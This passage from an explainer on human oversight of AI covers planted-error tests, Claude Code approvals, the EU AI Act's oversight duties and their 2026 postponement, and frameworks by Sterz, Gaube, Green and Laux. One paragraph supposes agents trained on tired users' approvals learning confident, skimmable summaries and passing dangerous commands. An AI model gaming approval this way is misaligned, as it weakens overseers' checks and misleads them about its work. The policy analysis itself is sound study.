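A third group of proposals would measure how well people oversee agents. An employer could plant known errors in an agent's work and give people who miss them a break, a different task or more training. It could also watch for review times that shrink while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without overseeing any better. An employee who knows the company times reviews can leave the window open and look at something else. Catching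 planted errors is harder to fake, so planting them seems the better choice if an employer has to pick one method.

The remaining proposals concern the job itself: enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, regular work without AI to prevent the kind of deskilling that researchers have looked for in colonoscopy, and an end to targets that reward volume. Mitchell and colleagues also want to separate the overseer from anyone who benefits when the output is approved. This is hard to arrange in programming because the programmer is usually both the agent's user and its only supervisor, and wants the task finished. A company could have a colleague review important changes, as many software teams already do with human-written code, but the colleague would have the same difficulty reading the agent's work.

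Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They point out that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise. Claude Code's users did adapt, by writing rules that let commands through and by turning the checks off, which made their work easier but didn't make them better overseers.

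Mitchell and colleagues also describe a danger that earlier kinds of automation did not have. Developers often train AI systems on people's reactions, and may treat an approval as a sign that the system did well. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will favour confident summaries, which make careful checking even less likely. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and have not measured it. They would accept approvals as training data only if developers checked them against an independent measure of how well people were overseeing. A developer who had trained an agent on the testers' answers in the seeded-error test would have rewarded it for 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands.

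## The EU AI Act: a legal duty to make oversight effective

Anthropic could decide for itself how much checking to leave to the users of its coding agent, but the EU's AI Act will soon give companies less choice over some other AI systems they sell or use in the European Union. The Act, in force since August 2024, treats some systems as *high-risk*, often because of what people use them for, such as ranking job applicants or assessing whether someone can repay a loan. People must be able to oversee these systems effectively. This duty falls partly on the *provider*, which puts the system on the market, and partly on the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it.

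Gaube and colleagues use one such system as an example in their framework. Job applicants record video answers to interview questions. Software transcribes the answers, and a model trained on 1,000 earlier applicants rates each person's fit from 0 to 100. Poor sound causes transcription errors, especially for people whose first language is not English, and these errors can lower the score. Suppose Greta, a hiring manager, has to oversee this system.

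### What the provider has to make possible

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text of the main provision after the July 2026 amendments. The provider must supply the system in a way that lets its overseers do five things.

| What the overseer must be able to do | What this means for Greta |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | She knows that poor sound can lower a score, and can tell when it may have done so |
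| Remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | She knows that a score of 38 may colour what she hears in the interview |
| Interpret its output correctly | She knows what a score of 38 measures and how uncertain it is |
| Decide not to use it, or override its output | She can invite an applicant who scored 38 |
| Intervene or stop it, so that it halts in a safe state | She can halt the scoring without harming applicants who are still waiting |

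The provider can build these measures into the software or tell the deployer what to arrange. The measures must suit the system's risk, autonomy and setting. The list applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so not every system needs a literal stop button.

The last two items are the easiest to check, because an inspector can override a score and see what happens. Finding out whether Greta understands the system's limits takes a test, which Article 14 doesn't require. The second item is the weakest, because a person can be aware of a bias and still have it. When researchers in the European Commission's hiring and lending experiment warned professionals about a discriminatory system, those professionals followed it as often as others followed a fair one.

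Being able to stop a system is not enough to meet the requirement for a safe state. Pilots of the 737 MAX could quickly disconnect the trim motor, but this also disabled the electric trim they needed to recover. Similarly, halting Greta's system is safe only if the software doesn't then reject everyone it has not yet scored.

For systems that use faces or other biometric data to identify people at a distance, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. If each checker wrongly confirms one false match in five, two independent checkers would both confirm 4% of false matches. If the second checker's judgement depends heavily on the first's, the formula that nuclear analysts use for high dependence gives 12%. The rule is therefore much more useful if the second person doesn't know what the first decided. EU or national lawmakers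 can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities where they consider the rule disproportionate, and these authorities are probably among the main users of such systems.

### What the employer has to add

The European Commission's *Article 26* covers the deployer, in this case Greta's employer. The employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the employer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities.

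The Act requires deployers to assign suitable people to oversight, but deployers remain free to organise their own staff and resources. The Act therefore sets no limit on how many interviews Greta may have to check in an hour. Long Beach's rule of one employee for every three self-checkouts is more specific about opportunity. No single ratio would suit every system, but the Act could have required each deployer to set and justify its own limit, as nuclear companies must justify their time margins.

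Without such a limit, an employer may produce evidence that shows very little. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that teams tend to point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. A chart shows that Greta has the job, but not whether she has the time to do it or what happens to her if she rejects the software's advice.

### When the duties apply

The duties for systems like Greta's were due to start on 2 August 2026. Less than two weeks before that date, the EU published the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed them. According to its preamble, the reasons were delays in preparing technical standards and guidance and in setting up national authorities.

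| High-risk systems | Duties start |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Products and safety components under the EU product laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Some systems may escape the duties for much longer. If a provider sells the first copy of a system before the relevant date, the Act applies to that system only after a significant change to its design. If Greta's company bought interview software in 2029 that first went on sale in November 2027, neither the company nor the provider would have to meet the oversight duties unless the software's design changed significantly. A public job centre with equally old software would have to comply by August 2030.

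Companies update software often, so this exemption may matter less in practice than its wording suggests, depending on which updates count as significant changes. If improving the overseers' screen counts as one, a provider has a reason not to do it.

These dates do not apply to every supervised machine. The EU regulates aircraft, road vehicles and, since the 2026 amendments, machinery mainly through separate laws, which are to include requirements corresponding to those for high-risk AI. Article 14 would therefore not apply directly to a driverless taxi, though it would generally apply to software that helps a doctor find cancer.

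The amendments also softened a general duty on staff training. Companies previously had to ensure that people who work with AI had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Now they must take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level. The updated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* keeps the stricter wording for people assigned to oversee high-risk systems.

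### A technical standard in draft

A *harmonised standard* turns a legal requirement into technical specifications that a provider can follow to help demonstrate compliance. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists human oversight among the requirements whose standards are still being developed.

The draft on oversight opened for public consultation in Germany on 7 August 2026, with comments due by 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). DIN, the German standards body, says the draft sets out terms, requirements and guidance for any sector, mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. It may therefore help the company that built Greta's software more than the one that decides how many interviews she reviews.

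CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards organisations responsible for this work, decided to speed it up. If the consultation on a draft is positive, they skip the final vote and deal with the comments in the next version. Companies are therefore more likely to have a standard before December 2027, but the first edition could still contain a flaw that someone pointed out in autumn 2026.

Even a finished standard would not settle what "effectively" means. A provider that follows it is legally presumed to comply, but a court can still examine that presumption. The Commission must also issue guidelines on how to apply Articles 14 and 26, but courts will still need some account of what makes oversight effective.

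### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose one. They start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk, as Article 14 does. In their account, a person is effective in overseeing a system if and only if that person has four things:

- *Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives none, and neither does a right to object that everyone ignores.
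- *Epistemic access* is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it. It doesn't have to be perfect.
- *Self-control* is the ability to decide on any available course of action and carry it out. Severe lack of sleep can remove it, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind is bound to wander.
- *Fitting intentions* are intentions that suit the role. The person wants to reduce risks, while giving due weight to the interests of users and others.

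The first three together amount to a common philosophical account of moral responsibility, so the definition of effectiveness can be shortened to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

The four conditions cut across opportunity, willingness and capacity.

| Condition | Nearest equivalent | Where the law covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Opportunity (controls and authority), with some capacity to use them | The abilities to override and stop, and "authority" in Article 26 |
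| Epistemic access | Opportunity (information and time) and capacity (knowledge) | The abilities to understand, monitor and interpret, and "competence" and "training" in Article 26 |
| Self-control | Willingness (attention and fatigue) | Partly, through awareness of over-reliance |
| Fitting intentions | Willingness (motives and incentives) | No direct equivalent |

Sterz and colleagues also count the provisions on overriding and stopping towards self-control. This seems generous, because a stop button doesn't keep anyone alert. They treat competence as something that makes the other conditions more likely to be met, rather than as a separate condition, so a failure of capacity usually appears as a lack of epistemic access.

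Dividing willingness into self-control and fitting intentions helps in assigning responsibility and choosing remedies. An Uber operator whose mind drifts after months of driving the same loop alone may lack self-control, while one who chooses to watch a television show lacks fitting intentions. On this account, only the second is morally responsible for missing a pedestrian. A threat of dismissal may make someone put away a phone, but it won't do much for a person who can no longer concentrate.

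### Testing the "if and only if"

Under the definition, meeting all four conditions is both sufficient and necessary for a person to be effective. There is a possible counterexample to each of these two claims.

Suppose Greta reviews an applicant called Hugo. She can hear that his recording crackles and knows that poor sound lowers scores. She is free to ignore the score, is well rested and wants to treat him fairly. She estimates that the crackle lowered his score by five points, when it actually lowered it by thirty, and rejects him. Her oversight failed even though she seems to meet all four conditions.

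Sterz and colleagues could reply that Greta's knowledge was not sufficient. That would preserve the definition, but if "sufficient" knowledge means whatever would have led to the right decision, nobody can tell whether an overseer has it until the result is known. An employer who wants to check in advance would have to measure how often people like Greta judge such cases correctly.

Conversely, suppose Ivan reviews scores at another company. He dislikes the software's vendor and wants his employer to cancel the contract. To build his case, he reassesses every applicant and corrects every wrong score he finds. This protects applicants very well, even though he doesn't intend it to.

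Ivan is arguably unreliable, because he might let a spectacular mistake through if it would embarrass the vendor more than a hundred corrected ones. This is a good reason to care about intentions, but it makes them a predictor of good oversight, not a strict requirement for it. People with unsuitable motives can do the job well while it happens to serve their interests, and an employer can influence those interests.

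The four conditions work better as a checklist than as a strict definition. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough in a particular setting.

### What the law leaves thin

Article 14 has several gaps when compared with the list. It names automation bias but no other bias, and it doesn't mention exhaustion or motivation. It requires that people can interpret the system's output but, as Sterz and colleagues point out, doesn't mention its input. Input matters in Greta's case because the worst errors come from bad recordings. A court could read a requirement about input into the duty to understand the system's limits, but a provider working through the list might miss it.

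The Act deals little with overseers' intentions because it regulates what companies do, not what individuals want. That is reasonable, since an inspector cannot observe an overseer's intentions. An inspector could, however, examine the overseer's incentives. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, a hiring manager is responsible both for finishing quickly and for noticing unfair scores. Sterz and colleagues call this a role conflict. The two duties conflict if the manager can correct an unfair score only by interviewing someone who looks less suitable on paper.

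The Act's heavy fines give companies a strong reason to comply, but they don't resolve this conflict for her. They might make it worse if the company responds by making her document every override. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who expect trouble explaining an override may not make one, which resembles what happened in the Polish job centres.

Overseers can also lose the motivation to do their work well when it is dull or hopeless. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran four workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science checked an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers across two exercises, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrate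 on borderline cases. They also wanted to have a clear role, understand how the AI reached its grades, contribute meaningfully to the work and have contact with other overseers.

These workshops explored what people need from the job, so they are weak evidence about how many errors a better design would catch. But they suggest that an employer could make people more willing by changing the work itself. "Support" in Article 26 might cover such changes, but the Act doesn't define the term.

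### Three levels of success

The framework of Gaube and colleagues covers what oversight should achieve, who in an organisation does it, and what could prevent them from acting.

They describe three levels of success, each more demanding than the last. In a *handover*, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches its limits. In *error detection*, the person finds bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In *synergy*, the person and the system together do better than either would alone.

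Ana and Ben, the imaginary reviewers of benefit letters, show how much the last two levels can differ. Each caught half of the 100 faulty letters. If wrongly stopping a sound letter counts as one mistake, Ana's review leaves 68 mistakes and Ben's leaves 320, which is more than the 100 the agency would have with no review. Ana and the computer achieve synergy only if she would make more than 68 mistakes writing the letters herself.

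Article 14 doesn't clearly require synergy. It aims to prevent or minimise risks from the system, and Ben reduces the number of faulty letters that go out. But he also harms the people whose correct letters he delays, and a company that records only the errors its staff catch will not notice this harm.

### Three layers of oversight

Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into at least three layers. In the hiring example, Greta provides *real-time* oversight of individual applicants, using a tool that warns her of poor audio and transcription errors. A technician provides *systemic* oversight by comparing scores and error rates between groups. A compliance officer decides whether the problems the others report are unfair to applicants, and can stop the scoring.

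The technician can see patterns that Greta can't. Suppose the software scores people who speak English as a second language five points too low on average, and scores within each group typically vary by about 15 points (one standard deviation). After 25 applicants, five of them second-language speakers, the margin of uncertainty (one standard error) around the gap between the groups is 7.5 points, so a five-point gap could easily be due to chance. After 300 applicants, 60 of them second-language speakers, the margin is about 2.2 points, and a gap of at least five points would appear by chance only about 2% of the time.

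Even then, the technician doesn't know the cause, because the groups might differ in relevant experience. To find out, someone with expertise in hiring would have to spend time assessing a sample of the original interviews without seeing the scores. This is one reason for the layers to work together.

The framework also distinguishes an overseer's *capability* from the *feasibility* of intervening. Greta may be able to ignore a score and judge an applicant herself. But if 60 recordings have poor sound and each assessment takes half an hour, she needs 30 hours. If the company wants a shortlist by tomorrow, that intervention isn't feasible, and more training would not change this. Feasibility also depends on the resources an intervention requires and the harm it might do if it is wrong.

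### A checklist for Greta's company

Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template. An organisation fills it in by describing the task, the AI system, the people and the organisation itself, and then does the same for each layer of oversight. It also records how overseers monitor the system, assess risks, make decisions and intervene.

Their completed hiring example leaves some important entries vague. It mentions limited time without saying how much, and it tells all three overseers to use their own discretion. The European Data Protection Supervisor's 2025 guidance and the checklist that followed can fill several of these gaps. Neither binds a private employer, but their measures would suit one.

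| Subject | Entry in the hiring example | Addition based on the EDPS's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Assessing applicants and interpreting scores | Practice on interviews that the software has scored wrongly |
| Authority | Greta may ignore a score | A written power to halt all scoring, without reprisal |
| Time | "Limited" | A maximum number of reviews per shift, with no other tasks during them |
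| Incentives | Quick completion of hiring | Credit for finding wrong scores |
| Evidence that it works | None for the overseers | Planted errors, with a record of how many Greta catches and how fast |

The company still has to choose some thresholds itself, such as how many transcription errors trigger a warning and how large a gap between groups makes the technician stop the scoring. It should choose them before the system goes live, because otherwise the people who want to keep using the software can decide after each problem that it wasn't serious enough to act on.

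Filling in the template can expose problems. In the hiring case, Gaube and colleagues noticed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. In Greta's company, all three overseers can send warnings. The company could require the compliance officer to answer each warning within two days, and suspend scoring if the officer doesn't.

Gaube and colleagues applied the template to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and found that it helped them think through responsibilities and risks. They did not compare organisations with and without it, so nobody knows whether it reduces harm. A company could also complete every box and treat the document much like the organisational chart. The row on planted errors is the hardest to satisfy with paperwork alone, because it requires a result.

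### Green's objection

Some critics doubt that better checklists can fix this kind of law. Ben Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world for *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). He argues that such policies assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, although the evidence suggests they often can't. He also argues that the policies make the algorithm look safe, which helps to justify systems that governments should not be using.

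Article 14 gives this argument some support. Oversight is meant to address in particular the risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. This can be read as reassurance that a human overseer does not replace a sound system, but it also means that overseers are left with the risks engineers could not remove. Bainbridge had described much the same arrangement in industrial plants.

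Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed. People sometimes catch a machine's errors, as the child-welfare staff in Allegheny County did, and researchers have learned something about the conditions that help. Sterz and colleagues warn against dismissing oversight before anyone has defined what would make it effective. This answers the claim that people can't oversee algorithms at all, but not the complaint that lawmakers assume they can without checking.

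Whether a weak oversight rule does harm depends on what would happen without it. Suppose interview software wrongly rejects 50 of 1,000 applicants, and an overseer reverses ten of those rejections, leaving 40. If the company would have used the software anyway, the rule helps ten people. But suppose the company's recruiters used to reject only 30 people wrongly, and it switched to the software because the rule made doing so seem acceptable. Then the rule has led to ten more wrongful rejections. Green's objection is strongest in the second situation, which a regulator can identify only by comparing the new arrangement with the old one.

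Green would instead put the burden of proof on the institution. Before a government body uses an algorithm, it should have to justify that decision and show evidence that people can oversee the system as planned. The public should be able to review its case. At Greta's company, this would mean testing hiring managers on scores known to be wrong before the software goes live, and not using it if they miss too many. The NRC's simulator tests apply the same principle.

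Johann Laux accepts much of this criticism in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024), but draws a more hopeful conclusion. Overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives, so institutions should expect them to fail and limit the damage. Democracies already do this with officials by limiting their terms, making them justify their decisions, having groups decide together and letting courts review the results. Greta's company could rotate the job, have a second person review a random sample of her decisions, and give rejected applicants a way to challenge the result.

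These safeguards would catch some failures that better training wouldn't, including dishonesty. But they cost money, and the second reviewer can miss the same problems as the first. Laux's safeguards and Green's tests are compatible, and a company would be wise to use both. People who can do the job when tested before launch may later stop doing it, which regular reviews would reveal.

Compliance is hard to test because, as Gaube and colleagues note, regulators would struggle to turn the legal requirements into measurable criteria. A regulator might still ask for a hit rate and a false alarm rate on known cases. Those figures would not prove compliance, but a company that can't produce them has little basis for saying that its oversight is effective.

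### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older EU law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, for example when the person has given explicit consent, but these come with safeguards such as the right to obtain human intervention.

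In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union made it harder for companies to avoid the rule by having an employee approve the computer's decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that people would repay their debts and sold the scores to lenders. After a lender refused one woman a loan, she asked for information about her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

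The AI Act is mainly concerned with what an overseer is able to do, whereas the ruling in the SCHUFA case depended on how much the score determined what happened. An override button that nobody uses could therefore help a provider comply with Article 14, but would do little to show that a lender makes its own decisions.

How often people override a score is relevant evidence, but like Claude Code's approval rate, it can't show by itself how carefully they check. A company worried about Article 22 might also encourage a few token overrides, which would make its process look more human without improving any decision. Knowing what the reviewers looked at besides the score, and whether it ever changed their minds, would be more informative.

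If Greta never invites anyone with a score below 50, whatever she sees in the interview, the software may already be making the decision in the GDPR's sense, even though she sends the rejection herself. The amended AI Act leaves the GDPR in place, so applicants can rely on this right before December 2027.
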